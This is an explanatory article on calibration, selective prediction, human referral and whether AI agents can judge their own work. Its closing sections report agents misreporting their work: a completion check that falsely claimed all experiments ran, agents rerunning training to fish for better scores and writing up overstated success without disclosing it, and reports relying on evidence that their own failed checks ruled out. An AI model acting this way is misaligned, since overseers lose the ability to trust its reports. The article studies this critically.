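*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioiodine treatment. On outside patients, its AUROC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and it predicted about 1.6 times as many cases as occurred. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes an ensemble that underestimated the risk of a long hospital stay after aortic surgery when it was used at a second hospital. It was almost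 perfectly calibrated in its own hospital, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. At the second hospital the intercept was 1.633, which means the actual odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds. A patient with a stated risk of 20% would have had an actual risk above 50%. The two hospitals may have had different rules for discharging patients, which even careful training would not have revealed.

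A model for coughing up blood in patients with bronchiectasis, a chronic lung disease, was wrong in both directions at once. *Hemoptysis risk in hospitalized patients with bronchiectasis* gives these figures for outside patients, divided into thirds by predicted risk:

| Third of patients | Average predicted risk | Share who coughed up blood |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21.4% | 2.9% |
| Middle | 35.7% | 34.3% |
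| Highest | 51.0% | 65.7% |

Since the direction of the error varies, a clinic can't protect itself by trusting every figure a little less.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem, because developers fit the temperature on familiar data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model classifying satellite images with added cloud had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after, with the temperature fitted on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that scaling improved calibration on mildly degraded images but worsened it on badly degraded ones, raising the ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of degradation.

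Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them on data from other scanners, places or populations. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar data and this shifted data. Scaling each model before averaging worked better on shifted data, while scaling the average tended to work better on familiar data. AutoHealth's report describes averaging first, which suits a test on patients from the same dataset but is the weaker choice for a clinic elsewhere.

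### Errors that cancel out between groups

A model that is well calibrated overall can still make large errors for particular groups, even in the hospital that supplied the test data. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for these errors. The method uses one set of patients to form groups with similar values on the features that predict the outcome. It then compares predicted and actual outcomes for each group in a second set, so that the groups are not tested on the data used to form them.

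The method was applied to two chest X-ray models that detect fluid around the lungs. Neither had a detectable overall error, but both underestimated the probability of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points in one group, which contained 3% of the images, and overestimated it by 5 to 8 points in another.

APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths, predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, but 8.1% did. Most of the error was in two groups. Among low-risk patients, half of the total, the score predicted 5.4% would die and 2.4% did. In a group of mostly ventilated patients, it predicted 21.2% and 16.9% died, though this result is less certain. In a moderate-risk group, it predicted 5.7% and 5.4% died, close enough that the test detected no error. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they added it after examining the same data.

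Such errors can fall unevenly on racial groups. In synthetic data based on a US programme that selects patients for extra care, a commercial score, converted into a prediction of chronic conditions, was right on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient against an actual 1.36. For the sickest third, the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions. About 49% of Black patients' records were in that group, compared with 33% of White patients' records. Even within the group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A better prediction for very sick patients in general would therefore close only part of the gap. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of cost, they found no gap within any group.

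Comparisons of calibration between groups also depend on the sample. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports that a model's calibration was far worse for African American patients in a small public sample of intensive care records. In the full database, calibration was quite good and the difference was much smaller.

Modenesi and colleagues test a group only if it has at least 100 patients, with at least 10 expected to have the outcome and 10 expected not to. AutoHealth's whole test set had 55 patients, so its report could not have established whether an 80% prediction comes true equally often for women and men, or for smokers and non-smokers.

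### What local data can repair

A hospital can adjust a model's probabilities using its own records, without retraining the model. *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden* (2026) shows how well this can work for an index that predicts deaths in children's intensive care. Swedish units had only 67% of the deaths the index predicted. The researchers fitted a correction formula with two adjustable numbers to 15,289 admissions and checked it on 3,894 others. In specialist children's units, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths rose to 0.97 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.25).

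Adjusting one number is sometimes enough to recalibrate a model when an outcome is more common in one place than another. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicted damage to the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease. The damage occurred in 2.4% of children in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another, and the researchers adjusted only the model's intercept to allow for this difference.

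A single correction can also do harm when errors differ between groups. APACHE IVa's predicted death rate was 2.9 percentage points too high overall. Subtracting 2.9 points from every prediction would fix the average, but in the moderate-risk group, where the score had been about right, the corrected score would predict roughly half the deaths that occurred.

Many hospitals don't have enough patients to recalibrate a prediction model reliably. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score for unplanned readmission at a large city hospital in Tennessee and two smaller, mostly rural ones. Under statistical guidelines, the smallest hospital needed about 15,300 cases to recalibrate the score, but it had 905. Recalibrating with the available cases improved calibration at the smaller hospitals on average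 but made the results more variable. Pooling the records of all three didn't help much, because at least 88% of them came from the city hospital. Repeating local records to reach the required number worked at one of the smaller hospitals but not at the smallest.

With enough data, the smallest hospital could correct the score's probabilities, but the method that Brown and colleagues used would not change how the score ranks patients. The score's AUROC there was 0.56, so even after a perfect correction it would be little better than chance at identifying the patients who will return.

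## Selective prediction: which cases go to a person

A clinic that has a probability for every patient still has to decide which patients a clinician should see. With selective prediction, it does this by choosing a confidence cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how much harm errors do and how much work reviews take, and the clinic can rely on it only after testing it on enough cases.

### Chow's rule

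Suppose a wrong delivery prediction costs the furniture shop $10 in refunds and phone calls. An employee can check an order and get the answer right for $3. If we set the cost of an error to 1, a referral to the employee costs *c* = 0.3.

If an error costs 1 and the system has probability *p* of being right, letting its answer stand has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. A referral costs *c*, so it is cheaper when 1 − *p* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.3, the shop should refer every order with confidence below 70%.

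This is Chow's rule, from 1970. With more than two possible answers, *p* is the probability of the most likely one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which *c* can vary from case to case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that a referral must also cost less than an error, because otherwise the system would do at least as well by answering every case.

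For the ten orders in the previous section, the rule sends orders 8, 9 and 10 to a person, because the system's confidence in them was 62%, 57% and 53%. The system gets one of the other seven wrong, so the shop pays $10 for the error and $9 for the checks. Checking none of the ten would have cost $30 in errors, and checking all of them $30 in wages. For a clinic that considers one wrong diagnosis as bad as 20 reviews, *c* is 0.05 and the cut-off is 95%.

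The probabilities need to be accurate mainly around the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. But if the cut-off is between 65% and 75%, an order at 75% that should be at 65% is not sent to a person when it should be. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule did poorly when the probabilities had large errors. That work proposed a separate cut-off for each class.

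AutoHealth's report recommends a cut-off on entropy, which can rank patients differently from the top probability. Suppose the model gives one patient probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, for an entropy of 0.69, and another 60%, 20% and 20%, for an entropy of 0.95. An entropy cut-off would refer the second patient before the first, even though the model has a 50% chance of being wrong about the first and a 40% chance of being wrong about the second. If all errors are equally serious, the top probability is a better basis for deciding whom to refer.

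### Coverage and selective risk

A lower cut-off saves work but lets more errors through. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the cases that the system answers itself. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage, the share of cases answered. The curve for the ten orders starts with the most confident prediction and adds the others one at a time, in order of decreasing confidence. The bars below show this curve turned on its side.

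| Orders answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | |
| 1–2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | |
| 1–3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | |
| 1–4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | ██████████ |
| 1–5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | ████████ |
| 1–6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | ███████ |
| 1–7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | ██████ |
| 1–8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | ██████████ |
| 1–9 | 90% | 3 | 33% | █████████████ |
| 1–10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | ████████████ |

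If confidence separated right from wrong perfectly, the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then climb to 30%. If confidence were random, the curve would be flat at about 30%. The jump at 40% coverage comes from order 4, which the system got wrong despite being 88% confident. To avoid that error, the shop would have to check seven of the ten orders.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Here it is 0.16, the average of the ten risks. A perfect ranking would score 0.06 and a random one about 0.30.

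Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on the ranking of the cases. If the ranking is good, a shop can therefore choose a cut-off from the curve even when its probabilities are badly calibrated. Chow's 70% cut-off could refer the wrong orders in that situation.

Among the cut-offs that still answer most orders, the lowest error rate is 14%, at 70% coverage. A shop that chose this cut-off would probably see a higher error rate on new orders, because it chose the cut-off after seeing which predictions were wrong.

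### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a way to choose a cut-off that allows for this. The user names a target error rate and an acceptable chance δ of missing it. The method then works through a set of cases with known answers that played no part in training:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and try the cut-off in the middle.
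2. Count the errors above the cut-off, and calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
3. If this upper limit is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which answers more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time.

With *m* cases above the cut-off and *k* errors among them, the upper limit *b* is the solution of

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = δ

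The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. Since the search tries several cut-offs, any of which could look good by luck, the method divides δ equally among them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets about 6.5% of them wrong. They set a target of at most 1% errors, with a 99.9% chance of meeting it. The network classified 78.6% of the new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. They used about 5,000 labelled photographs to choose the cut-off, far more than most clinics would have.

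When none of the *m* cases above the cut-off has an error, the formula simplifies to (1 − *b*)^*m* = δ. For a single cut-off fixed in advance and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the error rate is *b* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*). A limit of 5% requires 59 error-free cases, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

### The respiratory patients again

Xia and colleagues report that setting aside the 20% most uncertain patients raised the Macro-F1 score on the rest from 0.838 to 0.928.

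*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the three classes' F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The F1 score for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Precision* is the share of the model's assignments to the class that are correct, and *recall* is the share of patients in the class whom the model assigns to it. Suppose 15 patients belong to Class 2, and the model assigns 16 patients to it, 12 of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 80% and F1 is 0.77.

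The test set had 55 patients, so removing the most uncertain 20% took out 11 and left about 44. A score of 0.928 on those 44 probably means two or three wrong predictions. If so, five or six of the model's eight errors were among the 11 most uncertain patients, whereas a random choice of 11 would have caught one or two. So the uncertainty scores seem to help identify which predictions are wrong.

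They don't show that the other predictions are safe to act on. Three errors in 44 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%. Even with no errors, the upper limit would have been 6.6%, too high for a clinic that wants at most 5%. That figure also assumes that the cut-off was fixed in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search would try six cut-offs on 55 patients, which raises the limit with no errors in 44 to 10.3%.

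AutoHealth drew the curve on the same 55 patients that produced the 0.928, and nobody has tested a cut-off from that curve on other patients. A clinic that wanted to use one would have to set it before collecting new cases, and would need more than 55 of them to support even a 5% limit.

### Conformal prediction: a list of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. A clinic could act on the answer when the list has only one, and call a clinician when it has more. Suppose the clinic has 54 patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used to build or choose the model, and it wants lists that include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

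For each of the 54, the clinic calculates a score by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the true class from 1. A higher score means a worse prediction. The clinic sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (54 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 50th. If that score is 0.80, the list for a new patient includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 75%, 14% and 11% gets a list with one class, and the clinic acts on it. A patient with 66%, 24% and 10% gets two classes and goes to a clinician.

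If the new patient resembles the other 54, their score is equally likely to land in any of the 55 positions in the ranking, so there is a 50 in 55 chance (91%) that it is no higher than the cut-off. This guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, although poor calibration makes the lists longer.

"Resembles" here means that the cases are *exchangeable*, so shuffling the new patient in among the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities of what the clinic sees. Patients drawn at random from one hospital in one period are exchangeable, but a patient from another hospital isn't exchangeable with them, nor is a December order with orders from April. AutoHealth's 54 validation patients wouldn't be exchangeable with new patients either, because AutoHealth used them to choose between versions of its model.

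The 90% is also an average over all lists, and the clinic acts only on lists with one class. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single class and 40 get two or three. The longer lists are more likely to contain the correct class, so all ten misses could fall among the 60. The error rate among the patients the clinic acts on would then be 17%. To know the actual rate for those patients, the clinic needs to measure selective risk directly.

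### Learning to defer: is the person any better?

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally useful. In practice, people find some cases easy that models find hard, and the other way round. *Learning to defer* compares the person with the model on each case. If the person has a probability *h* of being right and *k* is the penalty for using their time, the system should refer the case when *h* − *k* is greater than *p*, the model's probability of being right.

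Suppose *k* is 0.05. For a patient with faint recordings and vague symptoms, the model has a 70% chance of being right and the clinician has a 60% chance. For a patient whose illness is obvious in the consulting room, the chances are 85% for the model and 98% for the clinician. A fixed cut-off of 80% refers the first patient to the clinician, who is less likely than the model to be right, and leaves the second to the model. Learning to defer instead leaves the first patient to the model and refers the second to the clinician.

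Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train such a system in a single step. They treat "refer" as one more class alongside the diagnoses, and the model learns when to choose it by training on cases labeled with both the true answer and the person's answer. The main obstacle is getting the person's answers. AutoHealth had no clinicians' diagnoses for its patients, so it could not have learned where clinicians do better. A system trained on one clinician's answers may also send the wrong cases to another clinician.

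### Referral with language-model agents

Developers can apply the same methods to language models and agents if the system gives some signal of confidence. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, described earlier, such a signal roughly halved the share of work that needed review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, chooses one of four verdicts and states its confidence.

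The researchers chose each agent's cut-off using half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. They wanted the agent and its reviewers together to get at least 76% of cases right. An agent passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on this combined accuracy was at least 76%.

| Agent | Right on its own | AUROC of its confidence | Sent to a person | Right overall, lower limit |
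|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 80.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its confidence predicts its errors less well. GLM-5.2 failed because the lower limit on its result was 72.5%, although it seemed to need the least review and its estimated result of 76.2% was just above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, which allowed so few cut-offs that the only one that worked was sending everything to a person.

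Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target when they chose the cut-offs. Across a range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs met the target on new cases. Without the margin, only 46% did, though all of them had met it on the cases used to choose them.

These results depend on an untested assumption that reviewers get 90% of referred cases right. The plan for GPT-5.4 would fail if they got fewer than 80.5% right, while the plan for Sonnet 5 would still work at 68%. Chatrath and colleagues point out that reviewers may do worse on referred cases than on average ones, because referred cases may be harder.

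Referral may still work better than showing a person everything. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people visual puzzles along with an AI's answer and its probabilities. The AI was right on six puzzles in ten, and the participants got 60.5% right. The researchers calculated that the score would have been 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and the participant's answer otherwise.

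The gain came from cases where people had overruled a correct AI. Participants agreed with 75.8% of the AI's correct answers, while the rule accepted 95.0%. The rule corrected 31.2% of the AI's errors, slightly fewer than the participants' 37.5%. The calculation reuses answers from just 20 people, who might behave differently if they saw only the hard puzzles.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

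Companies already sell selective prediction tools in radiology. An AI tool analyzes a chest X-ray and issues a normal report without a radiologist if its confidence that nothing is wrong is high enough. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oxipit, a medical AI company, received the first European safety approval for such a tool.

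Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for five of those studies.

| Patients | X-rays | Called normal by AI | Abnormal among those called normal | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
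| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Screening, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |

The selective risk in the fourth column is misleading on its own. The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet its selective risk is similar to the Moscow system's. Only three in a thousand of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, so a tool that called every X-ray normal would have been wrong just 0.3% of the time. When a disease is rare, a buyer also needs to know what share of sick patients the system misses.

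The review gives 42.3% as the weighted average share of X-rays that AI could sort out, but that is the plain average of its 12 datasets. Weighting by the number of X-rays gives 77%, mostly because of the data from India. The review also counts no false alarms in Moscow. That would mean 45% of the people screened there had an abnormality, while the review's own introduction puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. Some of the reviewers also ran the Moscow study. The reviewers conclude that the technology is ready for use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

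**Comparison with radiologists.** In the Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), the tool recognised 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had recognised 72.3% in their original reports. The tool missed ten abnormal X-rays, one of them with a critical finding. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the tool as Oxipit's ChestLink.

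Comparing those two percentages is a little unfair to the radiologists, because the tool also flagged 72% of the normal X-rays. A radiologist that cautious would also miss very little. In an American study that Vasilev and colleagues cite, the AI caught 98% of abnormal X-rays and radiologists 48%, but the radiologists correctly cleared 96% of the normal ones and the AI only 38%.

A later Danish study set the AI's cut-off so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as radiologists did in their reports. The AI's misses were more serious on average than theirs, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists know why the patient came in, information the AI lacks. With a stricter cut-off, the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists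 and could still have handled more than 20% of all X-rays.

The newest results come from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026). A commercial tool ran for a year at five National Health Service hospital sites in Britain without affecting patients' care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. The radiologists' reports disagreed on about 6% of those, but more than half of the disagreements came from mistakes by the software that had sorted the reports. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically important misses.

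The researchers report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 misses among all the X-rays. Among only the X-rays that no radiologist would have read, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. A hospital should use the second figure, because a wrong "normal" can't affect the X-rays that still go to a radiologist.

British hospitals can't yet use such a tool without a radiologist because, as Nash and colleagues explain, current rules require a person to sign off every report. They also point out that some patients with a normal X-ray, such as a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, may still need a CT scan.

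### Errors above the cut-off

A cut-off catches an error only if the system reported low confidence in that answer. In Chatrath and colleagues' tests, even the best agents were wrong on about one in six of the cases in the half where they were more confident. Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group. A user who wanted 95% of the unreviewed answers to be right would have had to review well over half of the cases with the tested agents. The tests didn't include the newest models, which may do better.

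Distribution shift can add errors without adding referrals. If only 60% of the furniture shop's 80% predictions come true in December, the shop should refer those orders under its 70% cut-off, but it won't because the system still gives them 80%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee doesn't apply here, since it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

With X-rays, the shift may come from a new scanner or a change in the patients. It is harder to notice once radiologists stop reading the images the AI labels normal. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* wants continuous, real-time detection of such changes before anyone relies on autonomous reading, but says reliable tools for it don't exist. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the "normal" X-rays. A later section covers such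 checks.

Referral can also help some groups of patients much less than others. Suppose a clinic has 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and the model is less accurate for the minority group but just as confident.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors before referral | 90 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
| Patients referred | 180 | 10 | 190 |
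| Errors among the referred | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Errors that remain | 30 of 720 (4.2%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 48 of 810 (5.9%) |

The overall error rate falls by almost half, but the minority does not benefit. These numbers are invented, though the conditions for such a result do occur. Modenesi and colleagues found groups of patients whose risk a model badly underestimated, even though its predictions were right on average. Nash and colleagues mention studies in which AI missed more abnormal chest X-rays in minority ethnic groups.

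A clinic can look for this by drawing a separate risk-coverage curve for each group. It could then set a stricter cut-off for the group with more errors, but that works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within that group. Each group also needs its own test cases. To keep the upper limit on the error rate at 5% for minority patients alone, the clinic would need 59 of their cases above the cut-off, with no errors.

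## Whether agents can judge their own work

The methods in the last two sections need many cases with known outcomes, but when an agent states that its own analysis is sound, there is usually only one analysis and no known correct answer to check it against.

The furniture shop can use last year's orders to test the 80% beside order 4471. Suppose its agent also says it is 90% confident in its finding about the courier. A language model wrote that 90% when asked how sure it was, and the shop has no earlier courier analyses marked right or wrong to test it against.

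Researchers get around this by giving agents many tasks with known answers and comparing the agents' confidence with the results. Most of these tasks involve programming, because a test can show whether a program works. Data-analysis agents also write code, but their mistakes include poorly chosen measures and comparisons, which such tests don't cover.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

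*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from real software projects. A typical solution changed about 107 lines in four files. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, this agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished code before giving an estimate.

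| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

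All the averages are far too high. The widest gap after the work was Gemini's, which solved 22% of the tasks and estimated 77%.

For all three models, the estimate made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the one made afterwards, although it used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code draws attention away from how hard the task is. But with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for Claude's 0.64 is 0.49 to 0.78, and the low end is no better than chance.

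Estimates made during the work were no better as a warning of failure. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

Looking for bugs improved calibration for every model. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost of a GPT or Claude review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task, an agent tried and failed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%.

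When most tasks fail, though, anything that lowers every estimate improves calibration, whether or not the reviewer has found real bugs. That seems to be all that happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, so their searches may have found real bugs. A simple statistical correction reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without a search for bugs. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would be close to 35% for nearly every task, so they wouldn't help anyone choose what to check.

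### Whether newer models do better

Those three models are now about a year old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Each agent attempted 165 general research tasks, which involve browsing the web and reading files, and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

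Faulty answer keys can make agents look more overconfident than they are. Of the 50 original tasks in the customer-service set, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key. When the key is wrong, an agent can solve the task, be rightly confident, and still count as overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty tasks, calibration improved noticeably.

Other tests still found large gaps between models' confidence and their success rates. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41 points. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks and 65% at the end, but only 31% of attempts succeeded.

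*Last Step Matters* also found that early confidence predicted failure poorly, which seems to conflict with the results from Kaddour and colleagues. However, the two studies measured confidence differently. *Last Step Matters* collected it from the working agent at every step, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent before any work began. The advantage they found for early estimates was also small enough to be chance.

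*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking tasks but should be recalibrated before anyone reads it as a probability. The way agents are trained may be part of the problem. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier calibration training rewarded accurate confidence in single answers, not in the outcome of a long task.

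### What a passed check is worth

Agents also check their work by running tests or inspecting the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands, as many data-analysis agents do. They restored the computer to the point where each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official test, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

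The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time. On average, these checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions and raised no objection to 90% of the right ones. The reported rates imply that about 31 in 100 first solutions were right, which gives roughly these numbers:

| | Agent's check finds an error | Agent's check finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 31 right solutions | 3 | 28 |
| 69 wrong solutions | 42 | 27 |

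Agents were right 93% of the time when they reported an error, but when they reported none, the solution was right only 52% of the time. A reader should therefore take an agent's own report of a problem seriously, but "all checks passed" is weak evidence on tasks this hard. It would be stronger evidence on easier tasks. If 80 in 100 first solutions were right, the same checks would pass 72 right solutions and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the passes would be correct. Someone reading a single report rarely knows whether the task was hard or easy for the agent.

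Checking was still worthwhile. The agents fixed about half of the errors they found, and their final solutions were correct 25 percentage points more often than their first ones.

A check can fail because it repeats the mistake it should catch. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch program included only one of the settings for them. The model's completion check took the list of experiments from that program, not from the plan, and reported that 41 out of 41 were done, although four planned experiments had never run. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient checking in 58. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) also describes agents whose code passed their own checks but then failed an independent evaluation.

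### Failed checks that don't stop the analysis

An agent may not change what it does next even when a check reveals a problem. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 data-analysis tasks based on factory quality control. For example, an engineer checks the gauge before analyzing why a product's measurements vary. If the gauge's own error accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the analysis should not go ahead. The researchers made some versions of the data that passed such a check and others that failed it at the same point.

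Across 13 models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 272 of the cases where the check failed, the agent had calculated and reported the result correctly, but it still made the wrong decision in 201 of them.

Those figures count an analysis as an error even if the agent ran it but left it out of its conclusions. Quality-control experts therefore read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the check had failed (95% interval 31% to 61%). A report can thus contain both a correctly calculated failed test and a conclusion that the test rules out.

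When agents were told that they were allowed to stop, one agent's share of correct decisions after a failed check rose from 23% to 79%, but that agent also became more likely to stop when it should have continued. The other 12 agents stayed below 50%.

### Research papers written by agents

The gap between a result and its description matters most when an agent writes up a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't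 improve performance.

Both write-ups implied success, and they overstated two things:

- **The scores.** Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's didn't mention them at all.
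- **The novelty.** Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work that the methods came from.

Such reruns can have a large effect. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Readers who see only the best score can't correct for this without knowing the number of runs. Owen and Bye point out that the descriptions of the methods were not directly false, so checking each sentence would not have revealed the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher by partly recreating the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and didn't mention that either.

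In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded Claude's results as they would conference submissions. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The paper that scored 2 was about the personas language models adopt. The reviewer objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, used a small, poorly justified training set, and relied on a measure that might be circular. The other paper was about detecting distribution shift in models that analyze tables. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called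 this conclusion "a huge leap".

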